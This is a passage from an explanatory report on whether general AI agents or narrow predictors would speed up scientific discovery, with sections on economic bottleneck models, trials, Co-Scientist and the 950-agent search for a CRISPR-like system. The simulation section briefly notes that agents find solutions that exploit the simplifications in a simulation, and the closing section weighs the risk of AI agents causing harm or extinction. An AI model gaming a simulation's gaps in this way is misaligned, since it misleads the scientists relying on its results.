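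The 0.7 weight on thinking may also be too high, because research labour includes the technicians who handle cells and the nurses who treat trial patients, and more thinking doesn't directly replace their work. If half of research labour were hands-on, the weight on thinking would be 0.35. A 100-fold increase in thinking would then raise output about 5-fold instead of 25-fold at an elasticity of 1, and about 1.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold at 0.5. The paper points out that AI might also take over some work that currently counts as non-labour spending, which would raise the weight again.

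The paper's forecast is compatible with slow progress in medicine because it concerns average progress across fields. The paper says a century's worth of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine did not advance at all, provided that fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. It predicts smaller speed-ups in areas where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development.

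### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are much less optimistic. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, model the whole US economy as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit output. Their formula for the benefit of doing some tasks infinitely well is:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's income that currently goes to those tasks. With s = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives the ceiling of 3.33 from the research example.

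Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates allow for companies switching tasks from people to machines, so Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between the tasks themselves must be lower. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, companies would probably have spent a growing share on them.

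At this elasticity, even perfect AI brings small gains until it can do nearly everything. If AI could do half of all paid work infinitely well, and that work made up about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%. If it could do 95% of all tasks infinitely well, output would rise about 3.6-fold.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as AI gradually takes over more tasks, including those involved in producing new ideas. They run two main versions:

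| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person, compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

These numbers are preliminary. The 13% figure was 19% in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft. In a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones raised the growth rate for 2040 in the faster version from nearly 10% to 13%. The numbers also depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks companies had automated in each decade. The idea that machines improve much faster than people is central to the model, but the data would no longer show this clearly if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

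The model also assumes that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so its elasticity of 0.3 is not an estimate of how well thinking can replace laboratory experiments. It is good evidence that an input can become vastly more abundant without transforming total output, but the elasticity for biology could be quite different.

### Experiments at AI companies

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity in research concerns AI research, not biology. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers at these companies test ideas by training AI models, so computing power plays roughly the role that laboratories play in biology.

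Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is above 1 if companies use over 1% more computing per employee when its relative price falls by 1%. Whitfill and Wu first measured computing by raw computing power and found an elasticity of 2.58. This would make thinking and computing strong substitutes, so AI could greatly speed up AI research without more computers.

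They then counted experiments instead. The largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this measure, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

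The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They did not know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used to train their main models. This assumption effectively fixes the number of full-scale experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply a ceiling.

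Measuring the elasticity in biology would raise the same problem. Robots have made it cheap to test a molecule on cells, while large clinical trials remain very expensive. A study might find that companies had replaced a lot of thinking with experiments if it counted cell tests, but the opposite if it counted trials.

### Getting more from the same laboratories

The weak-link models may be misleading about very large changes, because economists estimate elasticities from much smaller ones. In the table above, doubling the amount of thinking raises output 1.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 1. Researchers could easily miss a difference that small in real data, yet after a 100-fold increase the two results differ by a factor of nearly eight. The models could understate the gains from more thinking, but they could also overstate them, since the elasticity could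 fall as thinking becomes more abundant and researchers run out of useful things to think about.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives other reasons to doubt that the past is a good guide. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion, but Coey argues that companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. AI might also change how ideas are produced, for example by making it easier to combine earlier work. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

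The point about incentives is reasonable, but for decades drug companies have had strong incentives to shorten trials, yet trials have become longer. AI would need to find something those companies have missed or could not afford to try.

Extra intelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed to get the same information. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments. In the research formula, this is like having more physical work. At an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times the thinking would raise output about 3.3-fold, or about 9.3-fold if each experiment also became three times as informative.

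New instruments could have the same effect. Most of the major discoveries on Amodei's list are ways to measure or change living things, such as better microscopes and DNA sequencing. He also expects general AI to build more specialised tools like AlphaFold. If he is right, the input held fixed in the formula would soon change.

Eroom's law is the best reply to this. New drugs became far more expensive even as DNA sequencing and other instruments improved enormously. Other factors also pushed costs up, and costs might have risen even more without the new instruments. But a huge improvement in one kind of experiment can leave the main bottleneck in place.

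Better design also helps some experiments more than others. A biologist with a good model might choose 10 cell tests that reveal as much as 100 badly chosen ones. But if a trial needs to record 330 heart attacks to test a given drug on a given endpoint, even a brilliant designer can't reduce that number to 33.

### Moving money from thinking to laboratories

More thinking should also make laboratories more valuable. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work is 0.5, doubling physical work would raise output by about 18% today, but would nearly double it after a 100-fold increase in thinking. Investors would then have a much stronger reason to build laboratories. Charles Jones argues more generally that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

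Research organisations could pay for some of the extra physical work with what they save on thinking. Suppose thinking takes up 70% of a research budget and then becomes free. In Benjamin Jones's model, where laboratories can move a fixed budget between people and machines, free thinking alone would raise output 3.3-fold. If the organisation also spent the whole budget on physical work at current prices, it could buy 3.3 times as much of it, and output would rise about 11-fold. Jones notes that research is only about 3% of the economy, so the total budget also has plenty of room to grow.

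The 11-fold figure is probably too high for the first few years, because prices would rise if every laboratory tried to expand at once, and constructing buildings and training staff takes time. Money can pay for more robots and more trials, but it can't shorten the time needed to follow patients in a trial, and a drug for a rare disease may have only a few hundred suitable patients.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that robots will make the debate about elasticity largely irrelevant. Jones and Tonetti's weak links are tasks that people do, so they would disappear once robots could do them. The blog predicts robots that match a typical human worker by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This is a fair criticism of the slower simulation, in which full automation is many decades away. It applies less well to biology, where some of the weak links are cell growth and disease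 progression, which robots can't speed up.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) agrees that growth could accelerate a lot once AI has removed nearly all of the weak links, but he expects this to take a long time. His talk gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a successful demonstration in 2005. Amodei expects people and AI to find ways around the constraints within about a decade.

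The bone-scan endpoint for osteoporosis drugs suggests that finding a workaround for a constraint can be much quicker than proving that the workaround is valid. AI could have sped up most of the 12 years of analysis and paperwork, but the evidence came from trials that researchers had to finish first.

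## Whether general agents would remove the bottlenecks

Narrow predictors leave most of a project to people, and a general agent could help with almost any of that work that is done at a computer. Such an agent should therefore help a lot where skilled people are scarce or busy, and much less where scientists are waiting for cells, patients or buildings.

The table compares agents with human scientists who use narrow predictors. An agent removes a bottleneck if that step stops limiting the work. It eases a bottleneck if the step gets faster but still limits the work, and shares it if the agent would wait as long as the scientists do.

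| Step | Part that agents could remove or ease | Part that agents would share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Eases: finding targets and explanations in the literature | Missing data |
| Running tests | Eases: planning, robot instructions, fixing faults | Cell growth, length of exposure |
| Trials | Eases: recruitment, reports, gaps between trials | Treatment and follow-up, number of volunteers |
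| Regulation | Eases: preparing and reviewing documents | Producing the evidence |
| Manufacture | Eases: finding recipes, improving processes | Building plants, lifetime tests |
| Absorption | Eases: summaries, finding errors | Deciding what to trust and pursue |
| Writing research software | Largely removes | Checking results against the real world |

Software is the bottleneck that general agents most clearly remove. Many scientists lack the skills to build the programs they need, but Google DeepMind reports that scientists can now describe a program in ordinary language and get a usable version in minutes.

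### Choosing what to test

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, an agent system that proposes hypotheses. One agent searches the literature and suggests hypotheses, and another criticises them. A third compares them in pairs and gives each a rating, as in chess. Other agents then rewrite the best ones, and the cycle repeats.

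Ratings and rankings of Co-Scientist's output are weaker evidence than laboratory tests. The ratings rose with computing time across 203 research goals, but an AI did the rating. On 11 of the goals, experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three language models from around the start of 2025. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but its lead was small, since ordering the four systems at random would give each an average of 2.5.

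The best-known test concerned cf-PICIs, small pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance between bacteria. They spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. O'Hare explains in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that cf-PICIs occur in more than 200 bacterial species, even though they build their own virus heads but not the tails needed to enter a cell. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London found that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so a new tail can give a cf-PICI access to a new species.

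Before the team published its explanation of how cf-PICIs spread so widely, Penadés asked Co-Scientist the same question. It returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the first matched the team's. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés et al., 2025) reports that some of the other four opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

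Google DeepMind contrasts Co-Scientist's two days with the team's work over most of a decade, but the agent started from some of the team's results. It had the team's 2023 paper, which already described cf-PICIs stealing phage tails. The researchers had assumed that the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell, and Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it didn't make that assumption. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. The agent could have saved the team some false starts, but not the experiments needed to discover cf-PICIs and confirm the answer.

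### Three drug targets against two

Co-Scientist also suggested targets for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked it about proteins that control which genes are active. It proposed three targets, and Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher on the team, chose two others after reviewing the literature.

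The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells. They added a protein that causes scarring, then measured the scarring using a glowing marker in the collagen-producing cells. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. The drug against Co-Scientist's third target didn't work and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't work either.

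This is a good result for Co-Scientist but weak evidence that it chooses better than experts. If two of the five targets work and both sides choose at random, there is a 30% chance that both working targets will be among Co-Scientist's three. The comparison also involved only one expert. Growing and testing the organoids took about three weeks regardless of who had chosen the drugs, and Guan and colleagues note that many fibrosis drugs have done well in preclinical studies and then failed in trials.

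Gottweis and colleagues found the same gap between laboratory and clinic in acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30 suggestions, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. One, binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in most of the cell lines, but it had already shown limited benefit in a Phase 2 trial in patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned. Co-Scientist suggested trying it earlier in the disease, but testing that would require another trial.

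They also asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. In the most sensitive leukaemia line, it worked at one eighteenth of the concentration needed in non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed about 5 and 10 times as much as the control cells, so at best KIRA6 might suit some patients.

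Even so, Co-Scientist proposed drug targets, which a binding predictor can't do. Choosing the right target is a major weakness of current AI drug discovery, and an agent that chose better could raise the success rate in Phase 2. If the rate rose from 29% to 40%, the same number of Phase 2 trials would produce about 1.4 times as many drugs, though each trial would take as long as before.

### Agents that agree with each other

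Consulting more agents may not produce many more ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave about 100 papers in materials science and biology to 12 leading models from four companies, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. In materials science, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 different hypotheses, while one answer from each of ten models contained the equivalent of 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

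Bisht and colleagues think this is partly because companies train models to give answers that human raters prefer, which favours familiar ideas. If they are right, laboratories around the world could test similar hypotheses. It is unclear whether ten scientists who had all read the same paper would propose much more varied ones.

They also argue that agents are bad at revising their beliefs. They cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. The diamond experiment described earlier, in which agents rejected a result that agreed with their theory, shows that agents don't always handle evidence this badly.

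According to Bisht and colleagues, larger models and better tools won't fix these problems, because the training data still leave out failed experiments and unwritten laboratory skills. But in the same study, the choice of underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for only 1.5%. This suggests that better models could help considerably, although it doesn't show that making them larger would be enough.

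### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The search used about 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. This is a large gain in throughput on a task that needs no new experiments.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher in Copenhagen, then said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by his team. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had described the pattern in his doctoral research. The team had also shared its work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could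 not read them.

Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested. If so, people deserve some of the credit for choosing where to look. The dispute could also make scientists less willing to share unpublished results with agents, depriving the agents of useful data.

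As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Biologists will need experiments to find out, and will probably have to make the enzymes and see what they do in living cells. That should take much less than the 25 years that CRISPR took, because scientists know what to look for and have far better instruments.

### Running the experiments

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI could help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted a core set of biology tasks, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the whole set, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

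AI might still have helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. So few people completed the whole set of tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who already have the practical skills, or about agents that control robots.

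Agents have clearly sped up the planning of some experiments. In the tests described earlier, Claude designed proteins to bind targets, a task that has historically taken a specialist weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Making and testing the proteins still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. If design took six weeks and testing three, cutting design to a day would make each round nearly three times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from faster testing.

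The roboticist Ross King is more optimistic about connecting agents to laboratories. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he argues that a predictor answers a question someone else has chosen, whereas an AI scientist would form explanations, design experiments that distinguish between them, and revise its beliefs. King's robot Adam did this for yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam is good evidence that a machine can run the whole cycle, but it worked in a narrow field with experiments that robots could easily handle.

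Agents could also design better robots and instruments, which is probably how they could ease the laboratory bottleneck most. But somebody has to build each instrument, show that it works and get it into laboratories, so the benefit might take years to appear.

### Trials, regulators and factories

Agents could shorten a trial programme considerably if they handled its administration well. Suppose they halved the 20 months of gaps between trials. Suppose they also doubled the recruitment rate, saving 8 months in each of the first two trials and 4 months in a large Phase 3 trial that counts events. Together this would save two and a half years:

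| | Start to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional discovery | 14.5 years | 1x |
| Faster discovery, at Insilico's typical pace | 11.1 years | 1.3x |
| Agents also speed up trial administration | 8.6 years | 1.7x |

These are optimistic assumptions. The doubled recruitment rate comes from one study in one hospital group, and nobody has shown that agents can halve the gaps. If they could, they would save about three-quarters as much time as faster discovery does. Most of the remaining 8.6 years would be spent setting up trials at hospitals, treating patients and following them up.

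More and better drug candidates could also make volunteers scarcer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that if AI gets good at personalised treatment, each drug will suit fewer patients and trials will be hard to fill. Suppose 5,000 people with a disease are willing to join trials, enough for five trials of 1,000. If a new drug suits only a tenth of them, only 500 can volunteer, too few for one trial. However, a drug matched to its patients may work better in them. Doubling the size of the effect would cut the number of patients needed from 1,000 to about 250, so 500 volunteers would be enough.

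In regulation and manufacturing, agents would run into the limits described earlier. They could speed up document preparation, process development and the search for surrogate endpoints, but companies would still have to finish trials, build plants and collect shelf-life data.

Anthropic has started its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases. R&D World reports that the company did not say what it would do after finding promising candidates, when the slow and expensive part of drug development begins.

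### Making sense of the results

Agents can read papers and check calculations for busy scientists, but they also produce long reports that someone has to check. Google DeepMind warns that one invented claim can make a whole report worthless, and that finding it can take deep expertise. If a report depends on 50 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all 50 are right is 61%. If each is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance is 95%. More reliable agents could make checking much less of a bottleneck, provided scientists had good evidence that the agents were reliable.

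For now, scientists seem to improve on what AI produces alone. Bisht and colleagues cite a controlled study in which people and AI working together produced the best scientific outputs, and quality fell under full automation. In all three of Co-Scientist's laboratory validations, experts guided the system or chose which of its ideas to test, so none was the work of a fully autonomous AI scientist.

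### Can simulation replace the tests?

Agents would remove the biggest bottlenecks if they could build simulations accurate enough to make experiments unnecessary. A general agent has an advantage here over a narrow predictor because it could combine several models, write new ones and search old data for cases where the models fail.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives two reasons why general agents would have difficulty removing the bottlenecks. One is that existing data mostly show correlations rather than causes. In the 1990s, for example, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy protected women's hearts after menopause. But a large randomised trial halted in 2002 found slightly more heart disease among women taking combined hormones.

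Better analysis might have prevented that mistake. Statisticians later reanalysed one of the observational studies as if it were a trial, and most of its disagreement with the actual trial disappeared. But they already knew the trial's result. Without that result, they would have had trouble knowing which analysis to believe, and an agent would face the same problem.

Simulations also simplify reality, and agents are good at finding solutions that exploit the simplifications. If a simulated liver leaves out one way that drugs cause damage, an agent searching a million molecules for the safest could easily pick one that is toxic in that way. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* therefore recommends using simulations to filter candidates before real tests. Over time, laboratory results could make simulations accurate enough to replace more tests, but mostly in areas where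 many tests have already been done.

### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics shows what agents can do without a validation bottleneck. In February 2026, mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten unpublished research problems. Google DeepMind's Aletheia did best, solving six. One part of it writes proofs, and another looks for mistakes and sends them back to be fixed. AI has since proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

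Software is similar because programmers can often test code automatically. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, writes many versions of an algorithm, scores them, and uses the best to produce the next generation. It can run unattended if a computer can do the scoring. In a search for a new catalyst, a chemist still has to make and measure the best-scoring candidates.

The contrast suggests that slow testing holds agents back in biology and chemistry more than a shortage of ideas does. But easy checking probably helps with training too. Companies can train models on millions of mathematical problems with known answers, so the models may be better at mathematics than at biology. In that case, faster laboratories would help agents learn as well as test their ideas.

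### Would science lose much without general agents?

Some people worried about AI risk want to develop powerful narrow tools and forgo general agents. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He thinks controllable "Tool AI" could provide most of the benefits. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, makes a similar case and often cites AlphaFold. Their case doesn't depend on slow experiments, but slow experiments would strengthen it:

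1. Narrow predictors can already propose more than laboratories and clinics can test.
2. General agents would have to wait for the same tests.
3. So agents would add little to scientific progress.
4. General agents carry much greater risks than narrow predictors.
5. So forgoing them would avoid a large risk at a small cost to science.

The first premise is true of molecules and crystals but much less true of targets and explanations, where narrow predictors are weak. The second is only partly true, because agents would also have to wait for biological processes but might save years of administration and planning.

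The third step is the weakest, because small yearly gains compound. Suppose medical knowledge grows by 3% a year with narrow tools and 4% with agents. With agents, there would be 5% more medical knowledge after 5 years and 62% more after 50. Agents could also build better instruments and narrow predictors, so the gap in growth rates might widen. The argument therefore supports a pause of a few years much better than it supports giving up general agents permanently.

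The fourth premise is about AI risk more than science, but the bottlenecks affect it too. If slow experiments limit how quickly agents can cure diseases, they should also limit how quickly agents could develop some dangerous technologies, such as new weapons. But an agent wouldn't need regulatory approval or evidence of long-term safety to cause harm, and it could do a lot of damage through computers alone. So the bottlenecks probably delay the medical benefits more than the dangers.

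Delay would also cost lives. Nick Bostrom makes this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considers the interests of people alive today, most of whom will otherwise die of disease or ageing. About 60 million people die each year. A rough way to weigh this against AI risk is to divide the deaths that agents would prevent by the world's population of about 8 billion. The result is how much forgoing agents would have to reduce the chance of AI killing everyone in order to save as many lives as it cost:

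| What science would lose without agents | Deaths not prevented | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that prevent 1 million deaths a year arrive 2.5 years later | 2.5 million | 0.03 percentage points |
| A tenth of all deaths for 10 years | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| Half of all deaths for 10 years | 300 million | 3.75 percentage points |

If the bottlenecks are as hard to remove as the drug programme above suggests, something like the first row applies, and even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the delay. If Amodei is right that agents could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within a decade, the later rows are more realistic, and justifying the delay would take a much larger reduction.

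The calculation treats all deaths equally, although extinction would take more years of life from the average person than disease does. It also leaves out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that if future people count as much as present ones, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. But the calculation also leaves out agents' benefits beyond medicine, and the possibility that they would reduce other risks, such as pandemics. And forgoing agents reduces the risk of extinction only if other companies and countries forgo them too.

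How much science would lose also depends on which systems people forgo. Co-Scientist is general, but scientists choose its goals and run its experiments, so a rule against highly autonomous AI might allow it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict across all fields without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could still provide much of the help with hypotheses, targets and experimental design. Science would mainly lose the work that requires an AI to act for long periods without supervision, such as running laboratories overnight or managing a trial.
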